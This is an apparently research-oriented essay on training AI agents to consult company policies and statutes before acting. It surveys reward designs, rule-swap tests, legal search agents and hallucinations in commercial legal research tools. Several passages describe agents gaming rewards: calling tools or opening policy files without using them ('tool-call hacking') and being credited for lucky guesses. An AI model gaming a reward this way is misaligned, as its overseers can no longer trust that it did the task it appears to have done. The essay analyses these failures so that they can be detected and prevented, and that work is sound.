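A typical reward for a search agent credits correct answers and penalizes retrieval, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025). The balance is hard to get right. When Tang, Yang and colleagues rewarded only correct answers in *SAAS* (2026), the agent was searching in almost every run within 50 training steps. By the end of training, about half of its searches came after it already had enough evidence. The reward example also predicts this, since searching helped with many questions and carried no penalty.

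A fixed penalty for each search lowered accuracy compared with no penalty, and training collapsed at around step 250 as the agent stopped making searches it needed. The right amount of searching also changed during training, since the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

Tang and colleagues propose SAAS, a method in which the agent attempts each question in runs with and without search. If at least two of the runs without search succeed, SAAS penalizes every search on that question. If only runs with search succeed, it penalizes searches beyond the fewest used in any correct run. Training begins without penalties and adds them once accuracy stops improving.

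With a 3-billion-parameter model, SAAS answered 45.8% of questions correctly using 1.13 searches per question. Applying the penalties from the start cut searches to 0.95 per question but also lowered accuracy to 40.9%. This suggests that an agent needs to learn how to search before it learns when not to, and the same order would be sensible for looking up rules.

*Search Wisely*, the study by Wu, Zhang and colleagues that measured needless and missing searches, also proposes a training method, β-GRPO. It estimates the model's certainty from the least probable token in its search queries. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 only if that probability is above 0.4, and otherwise earns 0. Among steps where the model didn't search, 34.71% contained an error, compared with 42.04% under ordinary GRPO. The model didn't need 19.89% of its searches, compared with 21.10% under ordinary GRPO. The published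 reductions of 7.33% in missing searches and 1.21% in needless ones are therefore percentage points. The method needed a model that could already search, because training with this reward from scratch failed.

In *HiPRAG*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave agents feedback on individual steps. The model had to answer each search query from memory, and the search counted as needless if that answer matched what the search produced. Another language model checked the reasoning and conclusion of each step without a search, and if it found an error, the step counted as a missing search. A run with a correct answer in the right format earned a reward of 1, plus a bonus of up to 0.4 in proportion to the share of its steps with neither fault.

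They also tested the two parts of the bonus separately on one 3-billion-parameter model.

| Faults that reduce the bonus | Correct answers | Needless searches | Errors in steps without a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no bonus) | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| Needless searches | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
| Missing searches | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
| Both | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |

Training that discouraged only needless searches made the agent worse at searching when it should. When training discouraged only missing searches, errors in steps without a search fell by nearly two thirds, and needless searches stayed almost unchanged. Discouraging both gave slightly more correct answers, but an operator of a rule-bound agent may prefer to discourage only missing searches, since an extra lookup usually does far less harm than a wrong action.

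The two teams' figures on needless searches are hard to reconcile. The best HiPRAG model had a rate of 2.3% in its creators' tests, but when Tang and colleagues tested HiPRAG, it searched on every question the model could answer unaided. HiPRAG checks individual queries while SAAS checks whole questions, so both results could be accurate if the agent always searched but rarely asked for something it already knew.

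### Why a lucky guess passes

These methods transfer imperfectly to rules because they count a search as unnecessary if the model could have succeeded without it. That works for general knowledge that a model can reliably recall, such as the capital of France. But a model can only guess a shop's private return limit, so it needs to search even when its guess would have been correct.

Suppose an agent refunds headphones returned after ten days, within a 14-day limit that it never looked up. HiPRAG would count that step as sound because the refund was correct. If the agent had searched for a limit it could have guessed, HiPRAG would have counted the search as needless. Its bonus would therefore favour skipping the search, even though the agent risked making a wrong refund.

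If the limit were seven days, the refund would be wrong, but HiPRAG might still not flag the missing lookup. The model that checks the steps relies on general knowledge, and most shops would accept the return. The developer would have to give that model the shop's policy. HiPRAG also gives no bonus when the final answer is wrong. Most runs in the banking tasks failed even with all the required documents, so many agents that opened the right rule would get no bonus for it.

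SAAS would do more harm in this case. The runs with search disabled would succeed on the ten-day return, so the method would penalise every lookup on that task. If the default is right in 90% of tasks, SAAS would penalise lookups in most tasks, and the agent would have no way to recognise the ones where the default is wrong. β-GRPO has a milder form of the problem. It gives full reward to a correct run without a search but none to a correct run with a hesitant search, and an agent is likely to be hesitant when it first searches an unfamiliar rulebook.

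### A reward for opening the governing rule

A developer can avoid rewarding luck by checking the log instead of asking whether the agent could have managed without the rule. One possible reward has three parts:

reward = outcome − 0.10 × (policies opened) + 0.20 × (share of governed actions with the rule already open).

The outcome is 1 or 0, and the 0.20 is a credit for reading the governing rule in time. Suppose each task has one governed action and one rule. If the default is right in 90% of tasks, skipping the lookup still earns 0.90 on average, but looking up the rule now earns 0.98 − 0.10 + 0.20, or 1.08. Looking it up would earn more even if the default were always right, since skipping would then earn 1.00.

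*SEEDS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar choice in question-answering agents. The agents see a short preview of each search result and decide which to open in full, much as an agent chooses skills from their descriptions. An existing model can do this without special training, but Liu and colleagues report that training can improve its choices.

The credit should depend on the share of governed actions, because credit for each action would encourage the agent to take extra ones. The training set also needs tasks that no rule governs. An agent that opens a policy during one of these tasks loses 0.10 and receives no credit, which discourages it from opening the rulebook every time. The credit should not depend on the outcome, or the agent would learn very little from difficult tasks about when to look up rules.

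The developer also needs an accurate list of governing rules. If the list omits a rule that applied, the agent receives a penalty for reading it and no reward. A small penalty limits the harm, so the developer should set the penalty to roughly match the resources a lookup actually uses.

### Agents that open files without using them

One objection is that an agent can get the credit by opening the right file and ignoring it. When the default is right in 90% of tasks, that agent earns 0.90 − 0.10 + 0.20, or 1.00. This is only 0.08 less than it would earn by using the rule, and more than it would earn by not opening the file.

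Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, found something similar in research agents and called it tool-call hacking. Rewards for correct formatting and correct answers led agents to call tools without relying on what the tools returned. Some also came to use the same few tools whatever the question.

To counter this, their method requires the agent to say whether each tool result was helpful and to cite the passages it used. When the agent says "yes" during training, the researchers replace the cited passages with unrelated text and measure how likely it is to say "yes" again. That probability should fall if the agent relied on the passages. When the agent says "no", they insert a relevant-looking passage and check that the probability of "yes" rises.

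For rules, the developer can make the test stricter by changing the rule's content and checking what the agent does, as in the paired test for near-misses. If a customer returns headphones after ten days, the agent should give a refund under a 14-day limit and refuse one under a seven-day limit. An agent that ignores the policy will usually do the same thing in both cases and be wrong in one of them. If the developer gives the credit only when the agent acts correctly in both cases, the agent gets nothing extra for merely opening the file.

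Swapping also corrects the mix of tasks. If the default is right in 90% of tasks and the developer reverses the correct action in half of them, the default will be right in only 50%. Skipping then earns 0.50, while looking earns 0.88 before any credit. The agent also can't succeed by memorising the policy, because the text changes between runs.

When the rule is swapped, the grading program must know the correct outcome under each version, and every document that mentions the limit must be updated to match. Otherwise, an agent that reads the old limit in a list of common questions will fail because the documents conflict. The altered rules should also be plausible, since an agent might learn to follow a strange rule but overlook an ordinary one. This training makes the agent more responsive to whatever a policy file contains, so the operator has to control who can edit the files.

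Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, estimate an agent's reliance on a retrieved text without a second run. After each search, they calculate the probability of the agent's next step twice, once with the text visible and once with the model unable to attend to it. The agent receives a larger reward when the text made that step more probable. They report that this reduced reasoning that used search only to confirm a guess.

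With rules, however, confirmation is often a good result. An agent that suspects a refund is allowed and confirms this in the policy may be no more likely to take the same next step than it was before the lookup, so the method would give it almost no reward for a lookup it was right to make. The measure also shows only that the text influenced the agent, which could have misread it. A rule swap avoids both problems because the developer checks whether each version leads to the correct action.

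### Learning from demonstrations

Demonstrations can teach lookups to an agent that almost never tries them. The developer collects transcripts in which an agent opens and reads the governing rule before acting, then trains the model to produce the same steps. The transcripts can come from people, a stronger model or the model's own successful runs.

Selecting training transcripts by outcome alone would barely change how often the agent looks up the policy. Suppose an agent opens the policy in 30% of its runs, its default action is correct in 90% of cases, and looking up the policy leads to the correct action in 98%. The agent skipped the policy in 68% of the successful runs, compared with 70% of all runs. The developer therefore has to check the log and keep only runs in which the agent opened the policy before acting.

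Ma and colleagues started with demonstrations by GPT-5 and kept only those with valid citations and correct formatting. They then compared a model trained only on these demonstrations with one that also went through reinforcement learning. Another language model judged the answers.

| Question set | Demonstrations only | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (in training) | 45.5% | 67.2% |
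| 2WikiMultihopQA (in training) | 41.9% | 78.0% |
| MuSiQue (not in training) | 12.4% | 34.1% |

The demonstrations gave the model a consistent procedure, but it gained most of its skill in the second stage. On MuSiQue, a simple system that retrieved from every source scored 11.8%, and the model trained only on demonstrations scored only slightly higher.

An agent trained by imitation can also learn to read without learning when to stop. In the Medicare experiment by Sharifullin and colleagues, the logged runs were three to eight steps long, but a network trained to imitate them used all 20 available steps on every request. Sharifullin and colleagues attribute a similar result for another algorithm to the fact that each run includes several steps that open a passage but only one that stops. Demonstrations for a rule-bound agent should therefore include many tasks where the agent correctly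 acts without opening anything.

### A separate policy for asking for help

An operator who rents a model usually can't use reinforcement learning to change its behavior. A small program outside the model can instead learn when the model should get help. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) presents one such program, ARIA, for a cheaper model that can consult a stronger one.

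ARIA decides whether the agent should get advice at three points: before each new instruction, when progress stalls, and just before the agent delivers its result. It sorts the situation into one of 24 types, based on how far the work has progressed, whether the latest output shows an error, and whether the agent has already had advice. For each type, it learns from past runs whether a consultation improved the final result enough to justify it. Neither language model needs training.

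| Who decides when to consult | Coding tasks completed | Telecom support tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (cheaper model alone) | 18.0% | 72.5% |
| The agent's own planner | 29.3% | 87.5% |
| Random choice | 28.0% | 85.8% |
| ARIA | 48.0% | 93.3% |
| Nobody (stronger model alone) | 62.0% | 98.3% |

On the coding tasks, random choice led to almost as many consultations as ARIA did, so most of ARIA's advantage there came from better timing. The planner asked for advice only about once every two tasks, usually in the last third of the run. On a third set of tasks, done in a computer terminal, ARIA did no better than a fixed schedule.

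A similar controller could decide when the harness should open a policy. The decision might depend on which tool the agent is about to use, whether the governing rule is already in the context, and whether the customer has changed the request. ARIA learned its telecom policy from only 20 tasks, so a firm might not need a large training set.

However, a controller that learns from outcomes can learn to skip rules, just as an agent can. Raising the penalty for seeking advice from 0.10 to 0.50 reduced ARIA's consultations on the coding tasks from 2.78 to 1.55 per run and its success rate from 48.0% to 29.3%. A missed rule may also leave no sign of an error. Sowietzki and colleagues note that mistakes in the telecom tasks often concerned meaning or procedure and produced no error message.

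Better timing didn't ensure that the agent used the advice. In 58% of ARIA's remaining failures on the coding tasks, the main cause was that the agent ignored relevant input. An agent could also ignore a rule after a controller prompts it to look the rule up, and the operator would then need a check on the action itself.

Hao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, offer another way to learn without changing the model. Their system replays a task once with a single stored piece of advice and once with none, then compares the scores. If the advice lowers the score, the system works out whether the advice was wrong or an agent used it in the wrong situation. If the situation was wrong, the system keeps the advice and adds an exception to the description of when to use it. A firm shouldn't let software rewrite its binding policies like this, but it could use the replays to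 improve the descriptions agents rely on to choose a policy.

### When training omits a rule

Abouzahra (2026), in *Learning When to Withdraw*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model to handle situations where an agent should not simply go ahead. In simulated purchasing tasks, evidence could change and managers could withdraw permission while the agent worked. For each planned action, the model chose from eight options, including proceeding, verifying, asking permission, escalating to someone else and withdrawing. The prompt contained the full policy.

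The model was trained on worked answers from 3,000 scenarios. On average, the training carried over well to new types of scenario, where four fine-tuned versions agreed with the policy in 79 to 92% of decisions, compared with 54 to 63% for three models without this training.

Fine-tuning made the model worse at applying one rule, which the average score does not show. The rule prohibited certain combinations of actions and required the agent to limit the scope of the last action. No training scenario included such a combination. Across the two sets of test scenarios, the original 3-billion-parameter model applied the rule in 20 of 40 cases, and a 7-billion-parameter model did so in 29. The fine-tuned version with the best overall score applied it in none, and carried out the last action in full in 39 cases.

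That model had the rule in its prompt, so the fine-tuning seems to have made it less likely to follow a rule it could read. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Abouzahra trained each version only once and ran the original models at lower numerical precision. But a fall from 20 to 0 is a good reason to test rules that the training didn't cover.

Adding the right training examples can help. The model fine-tuned on the first training set wrongly withdrew 26 of 34 actions that still had valid support from another source. Three versions trained on a second set, which included such cases, each withdrew at most one. The second set changed other things too, so the improvement may not come entirely from those examples. Examples also don't always work. About a quarter of the training steps required the model to report an illegitimate event, but none of the four versions reported any in the main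 tests.

A developer who trains an agent to open policies before refunds and account closures should also test it on an action that wasn't in the training, such as an address change. The agent may have learned to check policies before all actions, to check them only before the trained ones, or to check them less often before other actions than it did before training.

### Testing the habit on unfamiliar rules

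Some search habits carry over to new sources. Ma and colleagues tested their agent with a biomedical search tool it had never used in training. It scored 45.6% on one set of biomedical questions, compared with 37.1% for a rival agent with access to the same kinds of source. Adding an irrelevant tool lowered its score by only 1.7 points.

A biomedical question obviously calls for information, though, while a refund request may not indicate that a rule applies. An agent could learn to search any library it was told to use and still fail to recognise when to search one unprompted. Most of these training experiments also used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The leading models are far larger and may generalise better.

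To find out whether the habit carries over, a developer can train an agent on the policies of several firms and test it on firms left out of the training. The test firms should have some rules that contradict common practice and some tasks that no rule governs. The developer should also leave one kind of rule out of the training, such as duties to notify a customer, because Abouzahra's results suggest that an agent can improve on the kinds it trained on while getting worse at one it didn't. The original model should take the same tests under the same settings, and the developer should repeat the training at least a few times, since two training runs can produce different habits.

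The number of test firms matters more than the number of conversations. If the trained agent passes at all five test firms, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that it would pass at more than 55% of similar firms (0.05^(1/5)). An operator who buys the agent should still test it on their own firm's policies, and again when the firm introduces a new kind of rule.

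## Searching statutes and regulations

Law is the hardest kind of rule for an agent to look up. A firm can rewrite its handbook so that an agent finds everything about refunds in one place, but it can't reorganise a country's statutes. Many of the tests and safeguards for company policies also require the firm to list every governing rule in advance, which is hard to do for law.

### What law adds to a company handbook

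A legal agent first has to know which jurisdiction's law applies. Unlike a shop, which usually has one returns policy, the US has a different unemployment insurance law in each state, so a search that leaves out the state can return a clear and current rule that doesn't apply. The US Department of Labor compares more than 100 features of these laws, and *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams of federal attorneys need over six months to compile the comparison.

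The agent also needs the version of the rule in force on the relevant date, which may not be the latest one. A court applying Article 74 of China's Criminal Law to a 2010 case, for example, must use the text as amended in 2009. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that the 2023 text leads to the opposite conclusion about probation.

A rule's definitions and exceptions often sit in other sections. *GraphCompliance* (2025) argues that searching for text similar to the query is therefore not enough to collect evidence for a regulatory judgment. *CRAwLeR* (2026) tests search tools on passages whose relevance becomes clear only through explicit cross-references. The answer may also be split between a statute and the administrative rules under it, as *Beyond Case Law* (2026) points out for fire-safety regulation.

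Finally, a court can change how a text applies, or strike it down, without changing its wording. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found that a legal research tool described a Missouri ban on camping on state land as law, even though it cited the decision in which the state's supreme court had struck the ban down.

### How often agents answer from memory

Statutes are public, so a model's training data usually includes many of them. The model is therefore more likely to answer from memory than it would be with a shop's private rules, and those answers are often more accurate.

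Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LRAS*, examined 705 Chinese legal questions that a model had got wrong. When a search tool was available, the model used it in only 202 cases (28.7%). They conclude that the main fault is the model's failure to recognise gaps in its own knowledge.

But searching corrected only 58 of those 202 answers. If it had worked equally well on the other 503, it would have corrected about 144 more, and 503 of the 705 would still have been wrong. Poor searching or poor reasoning therefore probably accounts for more of the errors than the decision not to search. The sample also contains only questions the model had failed, so it doesn't show how often the model skips searching in general.

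*Legal-R1* (Pang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the small model Qwen3-8B on LawBench, a set of Chinese legal tasks. With a search system but no special training, the model averaged 0.35 retrieval turns per question, counting both right and wrong answers, so it must have answered at least 65% of the questions without searching.

Agents search often when the request is openly for legal research. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave thirteen models 413 questions on US law, along with tools for searching the web and court decisions. Even the model that used the tools least averaged 21.5 calls per question. An agent asked to carry out a task, such as sending a notice to a tenant, probably gets a weaker cue to search than one asked a research question.

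### What search adds to accuracy

Practising attorneys wrote the questions for Legal Research Bench, and each question had an average of 9.4 grading criteria. An answer counted as correct only if it met all of them and its citations passed a check. The table compares five of the models with and without tools.

| Model | Correct with tools | Correct without tools | Tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
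| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 8.7% | 28.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 6.8% | 66.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 7.3% | 52.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 20.8% | 6.5% | 21.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5% | 2.9% | 112.3 |

Removing the tools lowered the share of correct answers by 22.5 percentage points on average across the thirteen models. These models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

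Many of the wrong answers were nearly complete. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the available marks, about twice its share of fully correct answers. Across all models, however, 29.5% of answers failed a criterion with the highest weight, such as the central legal conclusion. Another 4.3% met every criterion but cited a source that was invalid or didn't match the claim.

Models also did worse on questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting precedents or overlapping laws. They answered 20.4% of these questions correctly, compared with 29.9% of the others. The gap remained after Drozdov and colleagues controlled for the number of criteria and sources.

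As in the banking tasks, the models that made the most tool calls were not the most accurate. A weak model may search repeatedly after failing to find what it needs.

How much search helps also depends on how hard the question is. In experiments by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, search raised accuracy on easy questions only from 83.8% to 88.2%. On hard questions, models scored about 35% from memory, 39.0% when a fixed step retrieved documents for them, and 49.2% when they could search as they reasoned.

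Legal agents can make legal errors and still reach the right answer. In *LexAgentHallu*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) checked the full runs of Chinese legal agents for 27 kinds of error, including "exception omission", where the agent leaves out an exception that decides the case, and "premature closure", where it settles on a conclusion too early and then only looks for support. Among runs that ended in the right answer to an objective question, 68% on average contained at least one legal error.

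That figure would be lower on ordinary questions, because the researchers kept an objective question only if six other models had each failed it in all four attempts. But the result resembles the near-misses in airline bookings. *LegalAgentBench* (2024), an earlier Chinese benchmark with 37 tools, gives credit for intermediate progress, which it measures by checking for expected keywords.

### How developers trained legal agents to search

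LRAS combines demonstrations with reinforcement learning. Zhou, Cao and colleagues first dropped the questions that a large model answered correctly in all eight attempts, then generated demonstrations for the rest. They removed those with wrong answers or unhelpful searches, which left 2,675. For reinforcement learning, they selected questions that the trained model answered correctly less than half the time. The reward depended on the answer and its format, with no penalty for searching.

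The average score of the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 54.4% to 62.0% after the demonstrations and to 65.1% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also made repeated searching much more common. After the demonstrations alone, fewer than 3% of runs included more than one search, but after reinforcement learning the smallest model searched more than once in 49.7% of runs.

Practising on legal questions also teaches a model some law, so these gains don't come only from better searching. In the Legal-R1 experiments, training raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 27.9 to 45.9 even without retrieval.

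Legal-R1 trains one model to decide what to look up, while separate models process the search results and write the answer. At each step, the trained model requests a statute, requests a precedent or stops. When training the model on demonstrations, Pang and colleagues excluded the retrieved text from what it learned to reproduce, so that it learned to search instead of memorising the law. A model trained this way should handle changes in the law better.

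On LawBench, the trained system scored 57.4 when it decided when to stop, 54.0 when it had to search exactly once and 54.7 when it had to search three times. The fixed-search versions also used a different prompt, so the number of searches may not explain the whole difference. When free to choose, the system averaged 1.2 to 1.7 turns on tasks that tested knowledge and understanding, and 3.1 to 4.3 on tasks that involved reasoning, drafting or advice.

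The benefit of retrieval itself is harder to isolate. Adding the search system to untrained Qwen3-8B raised its LawBench score from 24.7 to 52.0. The model searched on at most 35% of the questions, so searching would have had to raise scores on those questions by an average of about 78 points to explain the whole gain. Other parts of the system, such as the separate model that writes the answer, probably contributed much of it.

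Fan and colleagues built an agent, LegalSearch-R1, to handle changes in the law over time. It can search the web and a database of every historical version of 16 major Chinese statutes. Each article is labeled with the dates it was in force, and the search tool removes versions that don't match the date in the query.

The agent learned to supply that date during training. It wrote 502 queries with an explicit date on one test set and 537 on another, while rival agents trained on the same data wrote between 97 and 227. The reward wasn't explicitly based on dates, but many training questions had answers that were correct only for a particular year.

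In one inheritance dispute from 2001 to 2004, the agent learned from the web that the rules on notarised wills had changed in 2021. It then retrieved the older Inheritance Law, under which a recorded will could not override a notarised one. Other agents applied the current code and reached the opposite result.

The agent scored 55.9 overall, compared with 50.6 for DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model working without tools. Almost all of this lead came from a task that required the exact text of an article as it stood on a given date. On the other six tasks, the agent averaged 49.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 48.4. The dated store helps the agent find the right text, but these results don't show that it improved legal reasoning much.

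### Errors in commercial research tools

Commercial legal research tools can give false or unsupported answers even when they retrieve documents for every question. In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three such tools and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claims.

LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered about 42% accurately and hallucinated on 33%. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on about 17%, but more than 60% of its answers were incomplete, partly because it searched only a library of practice guides.

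Many of the errors came from misreading real documents. Westlaw's tool attributed one party's position to the court and, for several decisions, reported the opposite of what the court had held. Lexis+ AI presented a rule as good law while citing the case that had overturned it. An agent that checked only that it had opened a relevant case would have missed all these mistakes.

The same Stanford group has since tested newer products on a different task. Afane and colleagues used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law to compare surveys by Westlaw and Lexis tools with those by STARA, a research system that some of them had helped develop.

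| System | Correct answers | Share of "yes" cases found | Share of its "yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% | 76% |

The results don't show whether the commercial tools have improved since 2024, because both the products and the questions differ. Westlaw's tool also limited each query to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the background.

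STARA attaches the relevant definitions, cross-references and parent provisions to each section before a language model judges whether the section applies, so it doesn't depend on the model to identify when a definition is needed. STARA still made errors, including misreading exceptions.

Some of STARA's apparent errors were mistakes in the answer key. For example, the federal attorneys had missed self-employment programmes in five states. After correcting such omissions, the researchers put STARA's accuracy at 92%. They rechecked only STARA's errors, so this figure is not comparable with those for the commercial tools. The omissions do show that an operator can't assume even an expert list of governing laws is complete.

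### Compliance systems that retrieve regulations

Compliance systems apply the same methods to a document or a planned action. At least one lets the model decide whether to retrieve rules. The agent in *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI* (2026) can search a collection of regulations, cite a provision, answer, or pass the case to a qualified person. The paper's worked example uses 16 principles based on UK financial regulation. The research agent in *LawThinker* (2026) can search 55,347 Chinese legal provisions and also decides which tools to call, without preset triggers.

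An agent that decides for itself whether to search can answer without retrieving anything. An operator can make the harness reject any answer that cites no retrieved provision, but the harness would still accept an answer that cites the main rule and omits the exception.

Other systems rely more on controls at the retrieval step. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a financial system in which a person approves each policy document before it enters the search index. When the agent retrieves a document to decide which identity checks a customer needs, the system confirms that the document is the current approved version and records the version and time. Approval takes time, so the agent may briefly follow the old rule after a policy changes.

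There is little evidence on how accurately such systems judge. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) reports that an agent with an index of 13 Canadian, Quebec, municipal and international legal instruments classified all 15 test texts correctly. With so few texts, we can be 95% confident only that its accuracy on similar texts is above 82%. The test also included no borderline texts, where an exception is most likely to matter.

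### Ending a tenancy

Suppose a landlord asks an agent to end a tenancy as soon as possible. The agent searches the statute for the notice period and finds section 20, which allows a landlord to end a tenancy with two months' written notice. It drafts and sends the notice. The statute is invented, but its structure is common.

The notice is invalid because section 34 bars a landlord from giving notice within six months of a repair complaint. The agent missed this rule because it searched only for notice periods, and section 34 is about repairs.

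| Step | What the agent reads | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Section 20 | The landlord must give two months' written notice |
| 2 | The amendment history of section 20 | The period was one month for notices given before 2025 |
| 3 | Other sections that mention section 20 | Section 34 bars notice within six months of a repair complaint |
| 4 | Section 2, on definitions | A repair complaint is a written complaint to the landlord or the council |
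| 5 | The landlord's messages | The tenant sent a text message about a leaking roof four months ago |
| 6 | Court decisions on section 2 | A text message counts as a written complaint |

The landlord therefore has to wait two months before giving notice, and the tenancy can't end for at least four. The agent would have had no reason to look for a text message about the roof until it had read section 34.

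The third step is the easiest to miss. Section 34 refers to section 20, but section 20 doesn't refer back, so an agent that follows only the references in the text it has read will never reach the exception. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) describes a system for the Japanese Civil Code that adds the articles cited by those it has retrieved, typically expanding a list of 10 articles to between 11 and 17. This method would not find section 34 from section 20, so the agent also needs an index of which sections cite a given section.

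Legal-R1 followed a similar path in a published example about whether a debtor who misses a court deadline automatically goes on a blacklist. It read the criteria for blacklisting, which depended on the debtor's ability to pay, so it looked up how the law defines that. Next it searched for exemptions and checked how courts apply the rules. The three provisions it needed were numbered one to three, so they were probably easier to find than section 34.

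### When the agent has read enough

Simple stopping rules fail in the tenancy case. *L-MARS* (2025) uses a model to judge whether search results are sufficient to answer a bar exam question. The prompt tells the model to accept the results if at least one contains a specific rule or exception that directly addresses the central issue. Section 20 would pass that test, so the search would stop there. The test suits a multiple-choice exam better because the answer options can hint at an exception.

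Stopping after a set number of failed searches is no safer. LexAgentHallu's instructions allowed most agents two failed statute searches per dispute before they had to try the web or finish. This limits the amount of searching, but a failed search is weak evidence that no exception exists. A limit on failures also would not have helped the tenancy agent, because its first search succeeded.

A better rule specifies what the agent must have read. Before taking a legal action, the agent should confirm each of the following.

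1. The law comes from the right jurisdiction and was in force on the date that matters.
2. The agent has read the whole section that permits the action, and the definitions of its main terms.
3. It has checked the sections which that section cites and the sections which cite it. It has also searched for limits on the action itself, such as "landlord may not give notice", including in other statutes and regulations.
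4. It has looked for court decisions that change the reading of the sections on which the case turns.
5. It has a recorded fact for every condition in those sections.

If the agent finds a provision in this reading that could change the action, it repeats the checks for that provision. It stops when a full round of checks adds nothing that could change what it should do. If it can't complete a check, it should tell the landlord what is missing and not send the notice.

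In the tenancy case, the agent can't stop at section 20 until it has checked which sections cite it. After finding section 34, it has to look up the meaning of "repair complaint" and search the landlord's messages. It can skip the sections on deposits and rent increases unless they limit the landlord's right to give notice.

Cost is rarely a reason to stop sooner. If an invalid notice costs the landlord $3,000 and another round of reading costs 20 cents, another round is worthwhile under the value-of-information rule as long as the chance of finding something decisive is above one in 15,000. The agent can't estimate a chance that small, so the list of checks is a more practical guide.

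The rule can still fail. An emergency ban on evictions might use different words and never mention section 20, and a court decision might be missing from the database. An agent can also complete every check and still misread what it finds, as the commercial tools did. Because an eviction is so hard to undo, a lawyer should review the notice and the list of sections behind it.

A builder can adapt the paired test for near-misses to this rule and run the tenancy request twice, once with the tenant's text message in the records and once without it. The builder should then repeat the test with exceptions found elsewhere, such as in a separate statute or a court decision.
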